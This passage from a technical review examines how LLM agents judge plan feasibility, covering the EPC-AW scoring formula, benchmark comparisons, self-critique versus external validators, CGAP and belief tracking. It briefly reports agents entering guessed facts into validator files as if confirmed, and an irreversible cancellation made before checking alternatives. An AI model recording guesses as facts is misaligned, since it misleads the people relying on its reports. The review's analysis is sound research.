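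- The Planner keeps the steps whose results fell short of the plan.
- The Diagnoser keeps the steps whose results met the plan.
- The Executor keeps both.

A round goes as follows:

1. The Planner writes nine candidate plans for the next step.
2. Each agent rates every candidate from 1 to 5.
3. Each agent predicts how the other two would rate every candidate.
4. A formula turns the ratings and predictions into one score per candidate, and the system selects the candidate with the highest score.
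5. The Executor carries out the selected plan and the Diagnoser checks the result. If the result met the plan, the evidence goes into the shared memory.
6. If the Planner gave its own highest rating to a different candidate, the Diagnoser writes a short warning, which Wang and colleagues call a constraint, and adds it to the Planner's memory.

One of the dentist agent's candidates might be to cancel the Thursday appointment, and another might be to search for Friday slots. EPC-AW would help if it chose the search and the warning then stopped the Planner from proposing the cancellation again.

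The rating scale makes this harder, because it mostly rewards coherence and detail, and "cancel appointment 4471, Thursday, 10:00" could have both. Even the lowest rating means only "weak feasibility", not that a plan can't work. An agent could give the plan a 2, the level for plans that rely on implicit assumptions, but only if it noticed the unstated assumption about Friday, which is the same difficulty the Planner had.

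### What the formula selects

Let $e_i(k)$ be agent $i$'s own rating of plan $k$, and let $\bar{e}_{-i}(k)$ be the average of the ratings that agent $i$ predicts from the other two. Each agent contributes

$$s_i(k) = \log e_i(k) - \log \bar{e}_{-i}(k)$$

and the plan's score $C(k)$ is the average of the three contributions. Wang and colleagues describe the selected plans as those whose ratings stay stable across agents with different information. Three invented plans show that the formula selects something else:

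| Plan | Ratings by Planner, Executor and Diagnoser | What each predicts from the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| B | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| C | 2, 2, 5 | 2, 2, 5 | 0 |

Plan A has the highest average rating, and its ratings and predictions all agree. But the formula selects plan B, because each agent rates plan B higher than it predicts the others will. A rule that favoured stability would reward scores near zero, for example by penalising the absolute value of each $s_i(k)$, and would rank plan A above plan B.

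EPC-AW is meant to catch plans like plan C. Suppose plan C is to fetch a page from a publisher after another of its pages failed to load in an earlier round. The Planner and the Executor have a record of the failure and rate the plan 2. The Diagnoser keeps only successful steps, so it rates the plan 5. The rating depends on the information the agent has, yet plan C gets the same score as plan A.

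The reason is that each agent predicts the others' ratings using its own memory. When the Executor predicts the Diagnoser's rating, it takes on the Diagnoser's role description, but its memory still includes the failed page, so it predicts a 2 when the Diagnoser would give a 5. The Diagnoser makes the opposite mistake and predicts that the others will give a 5. Each agent's rating matches its own predictions, so every log ratio is zero.

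In each $s_i(k)$, the memory stays the same and only the role description changes. A plan gets a positive score when agents rate it higher in their own role than in someone else's. To test whether a judgement depends on information, the system would have to keep the role fixed and change the memory.

### The opening round

All private memories are empty when a run starts, so the agents differ only in their roles. If the Executor takes on the Planner's role at this point, it has the same input as the Planner. The system generates ratings at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same output each time it gets the same input, so each prediction should equal the other agent's actual rating.

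In that case no plan can score above zero. The average of two ratings is never below their geometric mean, so the logs of the predicted ratings add up to at least as much as the logs of the agents' own ratings. The score reaches zero only when all three agents give the same rating, so in the first round the formula favours agreement, however low the agreed rating is. A plan that all three rate 1 scores 0 and beats a plan rated 5, 5 and 4, which scores −0.004. Plans with unanimous ratings all tie, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how the system breaks ties.

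These results follow from the printed equations, and the software may work differently. But better software couldn't make up for the lack of different information in the first round, when the dentist agent decides whether to cancel.

Later rounds don't add much variety either. Evidence from successful steps goes into the shared memory, which every agent can read, so the main difference between the agents' information is that the Diagnoser doesn't keep the failures. All the private memories record parts of the same run. If no step has looked up the clinic's opening hours, none of the three agents has them, and all three may give the plan to cancel a high rating. Agreement among agents that lack the same information is weak evidence that a plan is feasible. Kaddour and colleagues found something similar with three different models, which often agreed in their predictions about coding tasks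 and were usually wrong when they did. EPC-AW's agents share a single model, so they also share any errors in what it learned about clinics.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The log ratio resembles the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes how it asks each person two questions: what is your answer, and how do you think everyone else's answers will be distributed? In Prelec's version for large groups, person $r$, who gives answer $k$, earns

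$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j^r}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who gave answer $j$, $y_j^r$ is the share that person $r$ predicted, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer $k$. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

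Researchers have also used the first idea to choose among answers. For yes-or-no questions, the rule in *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) is to take the answer whose actual share is larger than its average predicted share, even if only a minority gave it. A good question to try it on, from *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), is which fruit Adam and Eve ate. Many people would say an apple, but the Bible doesn't specify the fruit.

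Suppose 60 of 100 people say "apple" and 40 say "not specified", while the average prediction is 80% for "apple" and 20% for "not specified". "Not specified" is twice as common as predicted, so the rule selects it. This can work because people who know the verse also know the common mistake and expect many others to make it, while those who make the mistake have no reason to expect others to give the correct answer.

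EPC-AW can't use that difference, because an agent that knows a deciding fact would have to predict that the others don't know it, and the agent makes its predictions with the fact still in its memory. In the fruit example, this is like asking the people who know the verse to predict the answers of others who also know it.

EPC-AW also never compares a prediction with the rating it was meant to predict. It compares each agent's rating only with that agent's own predictions, so an agent that wrongly expects low ratings from the others raises a plan's score, and nothing corrects the error. In the truth serum, $\bar{x}_k$ comes from people's answers, and the second term penalises bad predictions.

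Wang and colleagues call their score a heuristic and don't claim that the truth serum's guarantees apply to it. They note that their agents receive no payoffs, and the guarantees depend on people wanting a higher score. Their setup differs from the truth serum's in other ways too. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* lists the need for many respondents as a major drawback of the method, and restricts it to questions with categorical answers. Prelec gave another formula for groups as small as three, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains, but it compares each person's reports with other people's rather than using one person's guesses on both sides of the ratio.

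*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* trains a model using the large-group score, with groups of 64 responses. In one training group, the answers had all converged on one option but the predictions hadn't, and the group's score was higher than warranted. The same pattern raises Plan B's score, since its three agents all give a 3 but expect one another to give a 2.

Even when LLMs have different knowledge, it isn't clear that a surprisingly high rating from one of them is a good sign. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) examines why methods based on predictions of others' answers can fail when the respondents are different LLMs. It develops an inverse of the "surprisingly popular" rule and proves that this inverse has an advantage over majority voting. The result concerns answers to questions, not ratings of plans, but it is a reason to test whether surprisingly high or surprisingly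 low ratings identify better plans before building a system on either.

### Warnings in the Planner's memory

Selecting one plan doesn't stop the Planner from making the same mistake in the next round, so EPC-AW also keeps written warnings. Whenever the Planner's preferred plan differs from the selected one, the Diagnoser gets both plans and the shared memory and writes down what might be wrong with the preferred plan. The warning stays in the Planner's memory for the rest of the run, but the memory starts empty for each new question.

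The warnings depend on the formula being right. With only plans A and B available, if the Planner prefers A but the formula selects B, the Diagnoser has to explain what was wrong with A. A bad warning could mislead the Planner for up to nine more rounds, because the printed procedure has no step for removing one. Ties add more noise. If the Planner gives three candidates a 5, its "favourite" depends on how the software breaks the tie, and may differ from the selected plan even though the Planner rated both equally.

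Wang and colleagues print two of these warnings, one from the ScienceDirect run and one from the Theranos run. Under the Theranos warning, the Planner should not assume that information from authoritative or inaccessible sources is "fully obtainable", and should change its goal to something it can verify. This sensible advice would also suit the dentist agent.

But both warnings seem to come from disappointing results rather than from a disagreement about plans. In each account, the Diagnoser based its warning on a result the Executor had already returned. Many systems learn from failed steps without comparing any ratings. If the useful warnings are mostly reactions to failures, EPC-AW could do as well by writing a warning after every failed step and leaving out the predictions. Such a warning would also come too late for the dentist agent, which has already cancelled by then.

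### What EPC-AW was compared with

The experiments used six sets of questions. Bamboogle, 2Wiki, HotpotQA and Musique require the system to combine several facts. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing and tools, and MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. All three agents ran on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, and GPT-4o judged whether the final answers were correct. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

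They compared EPC-AW with three alternatives built on AgentFlow, a system that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, designed around a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer:

- No repair writes one plan and carries it out, without trying to diagnose or correct it.
- Retry has the agent check each new plan against the history. If the agent thinks it has misjudged the plan, it writes a diagnosis and plans that step again.
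- Rollback uses the same check but lets the agent return to an earlier step. The system restores its memory from that point and plans again with the diagnosis in view.

Rollback restores the system's memory but doesn't undo actions the agent has taken in the outside world. This matters little for a web search, but if the agent cancelled an appointment, the appointment stays cancelled after the rollback.

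| Benchmark | Questions | No repair | Retry | Rollback | EPC-AW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 48.3% | 51.5% | 52.3% | 58.1% |
| 2Wiki | 200 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 44.8% | 51.8% |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 48.3% | 51.3% | 56.3% | 61.0% |
| Musique | 200 | 9.3% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
| GAIA | 127 | 7.1% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 15.2% |
| MedQA | 300 | 67.1% | 71.0% | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Average | | 36.5% | 39.4% | 41.6% | 46.3% |

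On average, EPC-AW gained 9.75 percentage points over no repair and 4.64 over rollback. On two other models and four of the benchmarks, it gained an average of about 11 points over no repair and about 6 over rollback. It beat rollback in all 14 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some of the gaps are small. The lead over rollback on HotpotQA is about five questions. Repeating a run on the same questions shows how much the model's output varies, but not how the system would do on other questions. The two extra models may have been run only once, because each of their 32 percentages matches a whole number of questions, which would be a strange coincidence for averages of three runs. Still, the lead is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be luck.

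It is harder to tell how strong the alternatives were. AgentFlow's verifier checks after each step whether the result is valid and whether the system has enough information to answer. Wang and colleagues write that their no-repair version follows the original design but has no explicit feedback or diagnosis. If they removed the verifier, they compared EPC-AW with a weakened AgentFlow.

Retry isn't a direct test of the method that inspired it either. That method, MASC, comes from *Metacognitive Self-Correction for Multi-Agent System via Prototype-Guided Next-Execution Reconstruction* (2025) and detects faulty steps by scoring how unusual each one is given the history. In the retry baseline, an LLM judges its own plan instead. Wang and colleagues found no official code for MASC or for COCO, the system rollback is based on, so they wrote their own versions. In their main text, they call MASC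 "MAST", which is the name of Cemri and Pan's list of failure modes.

The absolute scores look less impressive beside the original AgentFlow results. Li and colleagues' untrained system used Qwen2.5-7B, an older and much smaller model. It averaged 47.0% on the same six benchmarks, slightly more than EPC-AW's 46.3%, and did better on every benchmark except HotpotQA. Different search tools may explain this. Wang and colleagues replaced AgentFlow's Google Search tool with their own pipeline and blocked pages from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and might have revealed answers. Their comparisons with the baselines remain fair in this respect, because all the systems used the same pipeline. But the search tool may affect the final score as much as the choice of plan does.

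Training the planner also helped about as much as EPC-AW did. Li and colleagues rewarded every step of a run according to whether the final answer was correct, which raised their average from 47.0% to 57.0%. No agent had to rate feasibility during the training.

### Cost

In each round, EPC-AW writes nine plans instead of one and makes six additional rating calls. These calls can run in parallel and take about three seconds each, so they add little to the time the system already spends on web searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that EPC-AW roughly doubles the number of tokens the system uses.

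That leaves open whether the alternatives would have caught up with the same budget. Accuracy was lowest when EPC-AW generated only one candidate plan per round. It rose most between one candidate and three, and continued to rise up to nine. This could mean that the formula selects well among the candidates, or that most of the gain came from the warnings, which can't arise with a single candidate. Picking one of the nine plans at random, with the warnings left on, would help to separate these explanations.

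### Which part produces the gain

Wang and colleagues tested EPC-AW with parts removed on four of the benchmarks. They also replaced the formula with a plain average of the three agents' ratings, apparently leaving the warnings on.

| Version | Bamboogle | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, no warnings | 45.9% | 40.0% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 36.9% |
| Formula only | 46.7% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 10.2% | 35.7% |
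| Average rating, with warnings | 56.3% | 52.3% | 50.7% | 11.6% | 42.7% |
| Formula and warnings | 58.1% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 15.2% | 46.5% |

On its own, the formula lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points, and the largest change was a loss of about three points on 2Wiki. Wang and colleagues suggest that the formula made the system too conservative, so it explored too little. They don't report how many searches each version ran, which would be a simple way to check this. Another possible explanation, based on plans like B, is that using the formula sometimes means rejecting a better plan.

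Adding the warnings raised the average by nearly 11 points, so almost all of the gain depends on them. The table doesn't show whether the gain also depends on using the formula to choose plans, because it doesn't include a version in which the Planner always carries out its own favourite but still receives the warnings. If that version also scored about 46%, the formula would be useful only for deciding when to write a warning.

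The formula did better against plain averaging, outperforming it by 3.8 points, but two-thirds of that advantage comes from HotpotQA, the smallest of the four sets. On the other three, its average advantage is 1.7 points.

The formula doesn't help alone but can beat averaging once the warnings are on, possibly because it more often picks a plan other than the Planner's favourite. The Planner's rating makes up a third of the plain average, so its favourite will often win and no warning will follow. The formula compares each rating with a prediction, so a high rating from the Planner doesn't give a plan the same advantage. More disagreements would produce more warnings, and frequent reminders not to assume things may help even when they are about the wrong plan. Counting the warnings in each version would test this guess.

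Plain averaging also comes closer to comparing judgements made from different information, because it uses the ratings the agents actually gave with their different memories. Plan C would average 3 and lose to plan A, which would average 4.

### From accuracy to calibration

No experiment compares $J$, the Planner's judgement that a plan can work, with $E$, whether it actually can. Wang and colleagues infer better calibration from better answers. That inference needs some support, because accuracy can also rise if, for example, the system writes better searches, gets more attempts at a useful plan or stops less often with too little evidence.

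The MedQA result is weak evidence for such other reasons. Wang and colleagues describe MedQA as a test of clinical reasoning that needs no outside retrieval, so misjudging what a search can find should matter little there. EPC-AW still scored 7.0 points higher than no repair. The evidence is weak because agents may search anyway. Before training, Li and colleagues' planner used Google Search for about two-thirds of its tool calls on MedQA.

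A later study, *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows that a system can reach a correct final answer on a retry without having corrected its original mistake. The study collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems on web tasks and gave three repair methods up to three attempts at each task. Starting again without any feedback fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the system to reflect on its failed answer fixed 4.3%, and having a separate critic review the answer fixed 3.7%. Neither kind of feedback did better than chance variation between runs.

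Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. These repair methods restart a run after it has failed, whereas EPC-AW and its baselines intervene during the run, so the figures don't apply directly to EPC-AW. But they show that a repair method needs to be compared with simply rerunning the task, and the EPC-AW experiments lack that comparison.

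One of their cases shows why accuracy is a poor measure of calibration. The task asked how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the systems extracted didn't contain the observations. With reflection or a critic, the system reported that it couldn't determine the rate, and the evaluator marked it wrong. In the plain rerun, the system answered 30%, stated that it was relying on general historical patterns, and was marked right. A benchmark that counts only correct answers scores this guess above a report that the rate can't be determined. The six benchmarks used for EPC-AW have the same limitation because every question has an answer, and a system gets no credit for detecting that its plan can't find it.

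Luan and colleagues also built a tool, SymTrace, that could provide a better test. It records every model and tool response in a run, replays them up to a chosen step, and then lets the run continue live. They used it to intervene at steps where a judge had spotted a visible symptom, such as repeated actions or a conflict between a plan and its outcome. A single intervention fixed 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. They didn't test separately how much of this came from choosing the right step and how much from the advice. The judge would miss a misjudged plan that hasn't yet produced a symptom, but the replay doesn't depend on symptoms.

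With such a tool, a researcher could stop EPC-AW right after it rates its nine candidates and prompt the Planner for the probability that each would reach its goal. The researcher could then run the plan the Planner ranks highest from one copy of that state and the plan EPC-AW selects from another. Repeating this over many steps would show whether EPC-AW's choices work more often than the Planner's. The Brier score would show whether the warnings bring the Planner's probabilities closer to the results. The researcher would still have to rule out execution errors before counting a failed plan as infeasible.

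Nobody appears to have published such a test or an independent replication of EPC-AW. A simpler check would be whether plans with higher scores meet their goals more often, as they should if the formula works as intended. Much of the data for this should already exist, because the Diagnoser records after every round whether the result met the plan.

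## Checking a plan with validators, tool catalogues and tracked beliefs

EPC-AW's three agents can all approve the plan to cancel Thursday's appointment because none of them has the clinic's opening hours. A check from outside the planner can catch a mistake in how the planner used the facts it had, or it can supply a fact the planner lacked. A second agent that rereads the log can only catch mistakes, while a search of the clinic's schedule supplies the missing opening hours.

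### What another agent can add

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat a system of LLM agents as a network that passes messages forward until a final agent acts. Let $B$ be the evidence that all the agents share, such as the request and any retrieved documents. Let $Z$ be whatever individual agents observe from outside, such as tool results. The final action $A$ has a loss $\ell(A, Y)$ that depends on an unknown $Y$, here whether a Friday slot exists. Their main result is that

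$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(A, Y)] \ge V(B, Z), \qquad V(B, Z) = \inf_{\delta} \mathbb{E}[\ell(\delta(B, Z), Y)]$$

where $V(B, Z)$ is the lowest average loss that any decision rule $\delta$ could reach from the same evidence. In other words, no network of agents can beat one ideal decision maker who sees everything the agents see.

The result assumes that the network is finite and has no loops, though a loop with a fixed number of rounds can be written out as a longer chain. It also assumes that any randomness in the agents' outputs is independent of $Y$ given the evidence. The model fixes in advance what each agent will observe, whereas a real agent chooses what to look up.

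If no agent observes anything new, adding critics or reviewers can't lower the expected Brier score below $V(B)$. For example, when the shared evidence supports a 0.70 chance of a Friday slot, the expected score can't fall below 0.21, however many agents reread the calendar.

Agents can also lose information when they pass messages. Under the Brier score, the expected increase in error is the average squared difference between the probability that the full evidence supports and the probability that the message supports. If one agent has counted the clinic's dentists but writes only that such clinics usually have a slot, the next agent's best estimate is 0.70, and it loses the 0.04 improvement in expected Brier score that the count made possible.

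This limit applies to ideal reasoners, which LLMs aren't. A good reviewer could correct an agent's estimate from 0.95 to the warranted 0.70 without learning anything new. Critics can therefore be useful, though the theorem limits how much they could achieve.

In one of Ao and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% as agents relayed a problem to each other. The later agents never saw the original question, so the loss is probably smaller in systems where every agent can read the request. Access to a lookup tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7%.

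A later experiment separates the two kinds of check more clearly. An LLM planner assigned appointments to providers using short reports from other agents. Two reviewers then examined each plan, one with only the reports and the other able to request the full records as well. The planner and the first reviewer each got five of eight assignments right, while the second reviewer got all eight after reading an average of 2.25 records. Eight cases is a small sample, but the researchers also listed every situation consistent with each report and found that the planner and the first reviewer had already made the best decisions the reports allowed, with an average error probability of 45%.

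### Self-critique and outside validators

Checks that add no facts should do best on classical planning problems, where the problem description contains everything that matters. One example is Blocksworld, in which the planner has to rearrange stacks of blocks. A program called VAL checks a plan by going through its actions in order, testing whether each action's requirements hold and then applying its effects. After the last action, it compares the resulting state with the goal.

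Ao and colleagues list external validators among the checks that bring in new signals. But VAL's result follows from the problem description, so it would give an ideal reasoner no new information. It can still give an LLM a lot of information, because LLMs make mistakes that VAL doesn't.

Early LLMs were poor substitutes for VAL. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) compared an LLM's verdicts on 100 plans with VAL's. The LLM passed 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so a pass raised the chance that a plan was valid from 55% to only 59%. The test was somewhat unfair to the LLM, because the system revised each plan until the LLM accepted it or 15 rounds had passed. The final plans were mostly ones the LLM had accepted, including any whose mistakes it had missed.

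*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, graph colouring and two versions of Blocksworld. Letting the model criticise its own answers made results worse in almost every domain, largely because it rejected correct solutions. Results improved in every domain when the answers were checked instead by a sound verifier, a program that always judges answers correctly for the problem as described.

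The verifier's feedback mattered little, since repeatedly asking GPT-4 the original question until the verifier accepted an answer kept most of the gain. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being right, 15 attempts would include at least one right answer 99.5% of the time, and the verifier would identify it. Real attempts at the same problem tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

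Stechly and colleagues concluded that LLMs should propose solutions and external programs should check them, a design called LLM-Modulo. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) describes the LLM in this design as an approximate knowledge source, and calls LLMs' own planning abilities "contested".

The case against self-critique has since weakened. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success on small Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3% without giving it feedback from a verifier. Their critique prompt listed each action's requirements and effects and told the model to work out the state after every step, much as VAL does. A majority vote over five critiques brought the results close to those with VAL's feedback.

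The method helped less on harder delivery problems, where success rose from 18.9% to 32.8%, and it didn't help Gemma-2 27B, a smaller model, on Blocksworld at all. All the models dated from October 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The results fit Ao and colleagues' theory, because Blocksworld descriptions leave nothing out and a careful reader can find every error. But having all the facts isn't enough by itself, since the critic in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests could read a full task description and still recognised none of the unsolvable tasks.

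*Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) found that a validator's error messages were occasionally enough to fix a nearly correct plan but didn't reliably make a weak planner succeed.

A run of rejected plans doesn't prove that a task is impossible. In *SokoBench* (2026), a reasoning model describes a box-pushing puzzle in PDDL, and a classical planner solves it. After three failed attempts, the system reports that it couldn't find a solution, but the puzzle may be solvable and the description wrong. A parser checks that the description is well formed, but a well-formed description can still misrepresent the puzzle.

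A checker may also be unable to tell whether a plan is valid. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), an LLM translates a plan into a formal model, and a program classifies it as valid, invalid or unknown. The researchers warn that counting unknowns as valid can make the system look more reliable than it is.

### From a tool catalogue to a plan

Most agents don't come with a PDDL description of their world, but they do have a list of tools with the inputs each one requires. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, built a system called CGAP that turns this list into a planning problem. For each tool $c$, it creates an action $a_c$ with

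$$\text{pre}(a_c) = \text{Av}(\text{In}(c)) \cup K_c^{\text{pre}}$$

$$\text{add}(a_c) = \text{Av}(\text{Out}(c)) \cup K_c^{+}, \qquad \text{del}(a_c) = K_c^{-}$$

An action can run only if the facts in $\text{pre}$ hold. Running it adds the facts in $\text{add}$ and removes those in $\text{del}$. $\text{In}(c)$ and $\text{Out}(c)$ are the tool's required inputs and possible outputs, and $\text{Av}$ marks them as available. The $K$ terms are optional rules that a developer writes by hand, such as requiring cellular service to send a message.

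The dentist agent's tools might look like this:

| Tool | Requires | Can make available |
|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | Nothing | Appointment ID, clinic ID |
| Search slots | Clinic ID, date | Slot ID |
| Book | Slot ID | Confirmation |
| Cancel | Appointment ID | Confirmation |

An LLM turns the request into goals, here cancelling Thursday and booking Friday. A classical planner then searches for the shortest sequence of actions that achieves them. Booking requires a slot ID, so every valid plan includes a slot search before the booking.

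However, nothing in the table requires the agent to search before it cancels. "Read, cancel, search, book" is as valid and as short as "read, search, cancel, book". CGAP's tie-breaking rule considers supporting steps before requested ones, so it would probably search first, but only by luck. A developer could enforce this order by requiring a slot ID for cancelling. CGAP marks an output as available at run time only when a tool has returned it, so the agent could not then cancel if the clinic had no free slots. But this requirement would also block users who just want to cancel, so moving an appointment would need its own tool.

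The planner's search either returns a plan, reports NOPLAN after exploring every reachable state, or reports LIMIT after exploring 2,048 states without an answer. NOPLAN proves that no sequence of calls that passes CGAP's checks can complete the request, given the catalogue as compiled, whereas after LIMIT such a sequence may still exist. NOPLAN and LIMIT together ended 11% of turns, but Shrestha and colleagues didn't measure how often each occurred, so it isn't clear how useful the proof is in practice.

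If the slot-search tool were missing, no action could produce a slot ID and the planner would return NOPLAN. If the booking tool were missing, the LLM that reads the request would have to detect the gap. If the clinic closes at noon, the planner still returns a plan, because the search tool could in principle return a slot.

### How much the planner contributes

Shrestha and colleagues compared CGAP with an ordinary tool-calling agent on four benchmarks, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini. CGAP scored between 5.1 and 28.9 points higher. An ordinary agent that used a similar number of tokens to check its own work gained 3.0 to 6.1 points.

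One experiment isolated the planner's contribution by replacing it with an LLM that received the same goals, facts and actions. A program checked each plan and allowed one repair. Even so, 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b ended with an invalid plan, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B and 4% for GPT-5 mini. A second repair might have lowered these figures.

Even on tasks where the LLM's plans were always valid, the classical planner led by 9.8 points. The LLM's valid plans sometimes changed the device's settings unnecessarily or in a poor order. These tasks weren't a random sample, so 9.8 points is only a rough estimate of the effect. With GPT-5 mini, the classical planner's overall advantage was between −0.1 and 4.8 points, and only one of the five differences was clearly above zero. Stronger models may therefore gain little from a classical planner.

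CGAP's advantage comes partly from the information in its hand-written rules and partly from making better use of that information. On tasks where one device setting affects another, the ordinary gpt-oss-20b agent scored 62.8 and CGAP scored 98.4. Adding CGAP's rules to the ordinary agent's prompt raised its score to 79.6, closing about half of the gap.

CGAP also helped when a tool was missing. On ToolSandbox tasks of this kind, gpt-oss-20b scored 34.2 as an ordinary agent, 55.8 in CGAP with an LLM writing the plans, and 63.6 in CGAP with the classical planner. Most of the gain came from the parts of CGAP other than the classical planner, which make an LLM list the requested results before acting. Cheng and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why their planner–executor pairs stopped more often.

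### Tracking what is still possible

In a CGAP plan, a fact is either available or not. *Belief-State Engine* instead gives each possible state of the world a probability and updates it after every action and observation. The LLM chooses the next action using only the current probabilities, not the log.

If $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$, an update after action $a$ and observation $o$ has two steps:

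$$\bar{b}(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a)\, \bar{b}(s')}{\sum_{s''} Z(o \mid s'', a)\, \bar{b}(s'')}$$

The first step predicts the new state using $T$, which describes how actions change the world. The second step uses $Z$, the probability of each observation in each state, to raise the probability of states that fit the observation and lower that of the others.

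The main test was a standard problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. At first, each side has a probability of 0.5. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing. If the agent then hears the tiger on the left, the probability of "left" becomes

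$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.5}{0.85 \times 0.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5} = 0.85$$

Opening the right-hand door now has an expected value of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so 85% confidence isn't enough. A second sound from the left raises the probability to 0.97 and the expected value to about 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the probability returns to 0.5.

With GPT-4o choosing the actions, the engine's agent opened the safe door in 38 of 40 episodes. An agent that saw only the latest observation and one that kept a written description of its beliefs each succeeded in 32. Both always opened a door on the first turn, while the engine's agent listened 1.45 times on average. The engine's agent also seems to have used the probabilities it received. When the researchers switched off the second update step, the probabilities stayed at 0.5, and the agent was still listening when time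 ran out in 23 of 25 episodes.

These results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A separate run of the same set-up succeeded in only 21 of 25 episodes. The paper also reports that the engine's average return was clearly different from zero, but its interval, −4.41 to 8.24, includes zero. On a larger task, a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, the engine had no clear advantage in return and had the worst Brier score of the three.

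The abstract also mentions six comparison methods, but the researchers ran only two. They left out ReAct, so the experiments don't test the paper's central argument that a tracked belief works better than a growing text log.

### Facts that nobody recorded

VAL, CGAP and the Belief-State Engine all depend on someone's description of the world. If VAL's input file lists a slot as free at three on Friday, VAL will approve a plan to book it. Huang and colleagues' aggressive agents wrote files like this, entering guessed connections as facts.

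A tracked belief can fail in the same way. Suppose the dentist agent's model includes a free slot at one, two or three o'clock, but not the possibility that the clinic is closed. "Closed" then has a probability of zero, and because each update multiplies the old probability, it stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If an observation is impossible under every listed state, the engine flags it for a person to review, but that warning would come too late if the agent had cancelled the Thursday appointment before searching. *Belief-State Engine* acknowledges that none of its guarantees hold when the model of the world is wrong.

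Passing a check should therefore raise confidence only in what the check covers. CGAP's planner would approve the dentist plan whether or not the clinic is open on Friday afternoon, so its approval gives no information about the slot. A warranted estimate of 0.70 should stay at 0.70. An agent that raises its estimate to 0.95 after reading "plan validated" has become overconfident, even though the check worked correctly.

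Validators can still help diagnose a failed run. An evaluator can check the plan once against the facts the agent had and once against the true facts. If the plan fails the first check, the agent misused information it had. If it passes the first and fails the second, the plan depended on a fact the agent lacked or had wrong.

### When a check is worth its cost

Self-critique makes sense when the request already contains everything the agent needs. It requires extra model calls, and the critic may only become more pessimistic, as GPT's bug-finding reviewer did in Kaddour and colleagues' tests.

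Validators take little compute to run, but someone has to write the rules. That work is easier to justify for a booking system that handles thousands of similar requests than for a single task. CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent on three benchmarks. The extra tokens are most worthwhile for weaker models and for tools that depend on one another's settings. *SokoBench* reports that its pipeline was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone.

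Tracking a belief suits problems with few possible states and with observations whose error rates are known, such as repeated readings from a noisy sensor. It would be excessive for a clinic whose website shows the schedule accurately.

Asking a person is worthwhile when the expected loss from letting the agent decide is greater than the expected loss from review, including delays and the reviewer's mistakes. Ao and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal given the available information. Overconfidence distorts this comparison, as it does the decision to search. An agent that is 95% sure of a Friday slot will not ask anyone to phone the clinic. It is therefore safer for the developer to require a check before any action that is hard to undo than to rely on the agent's confidence.
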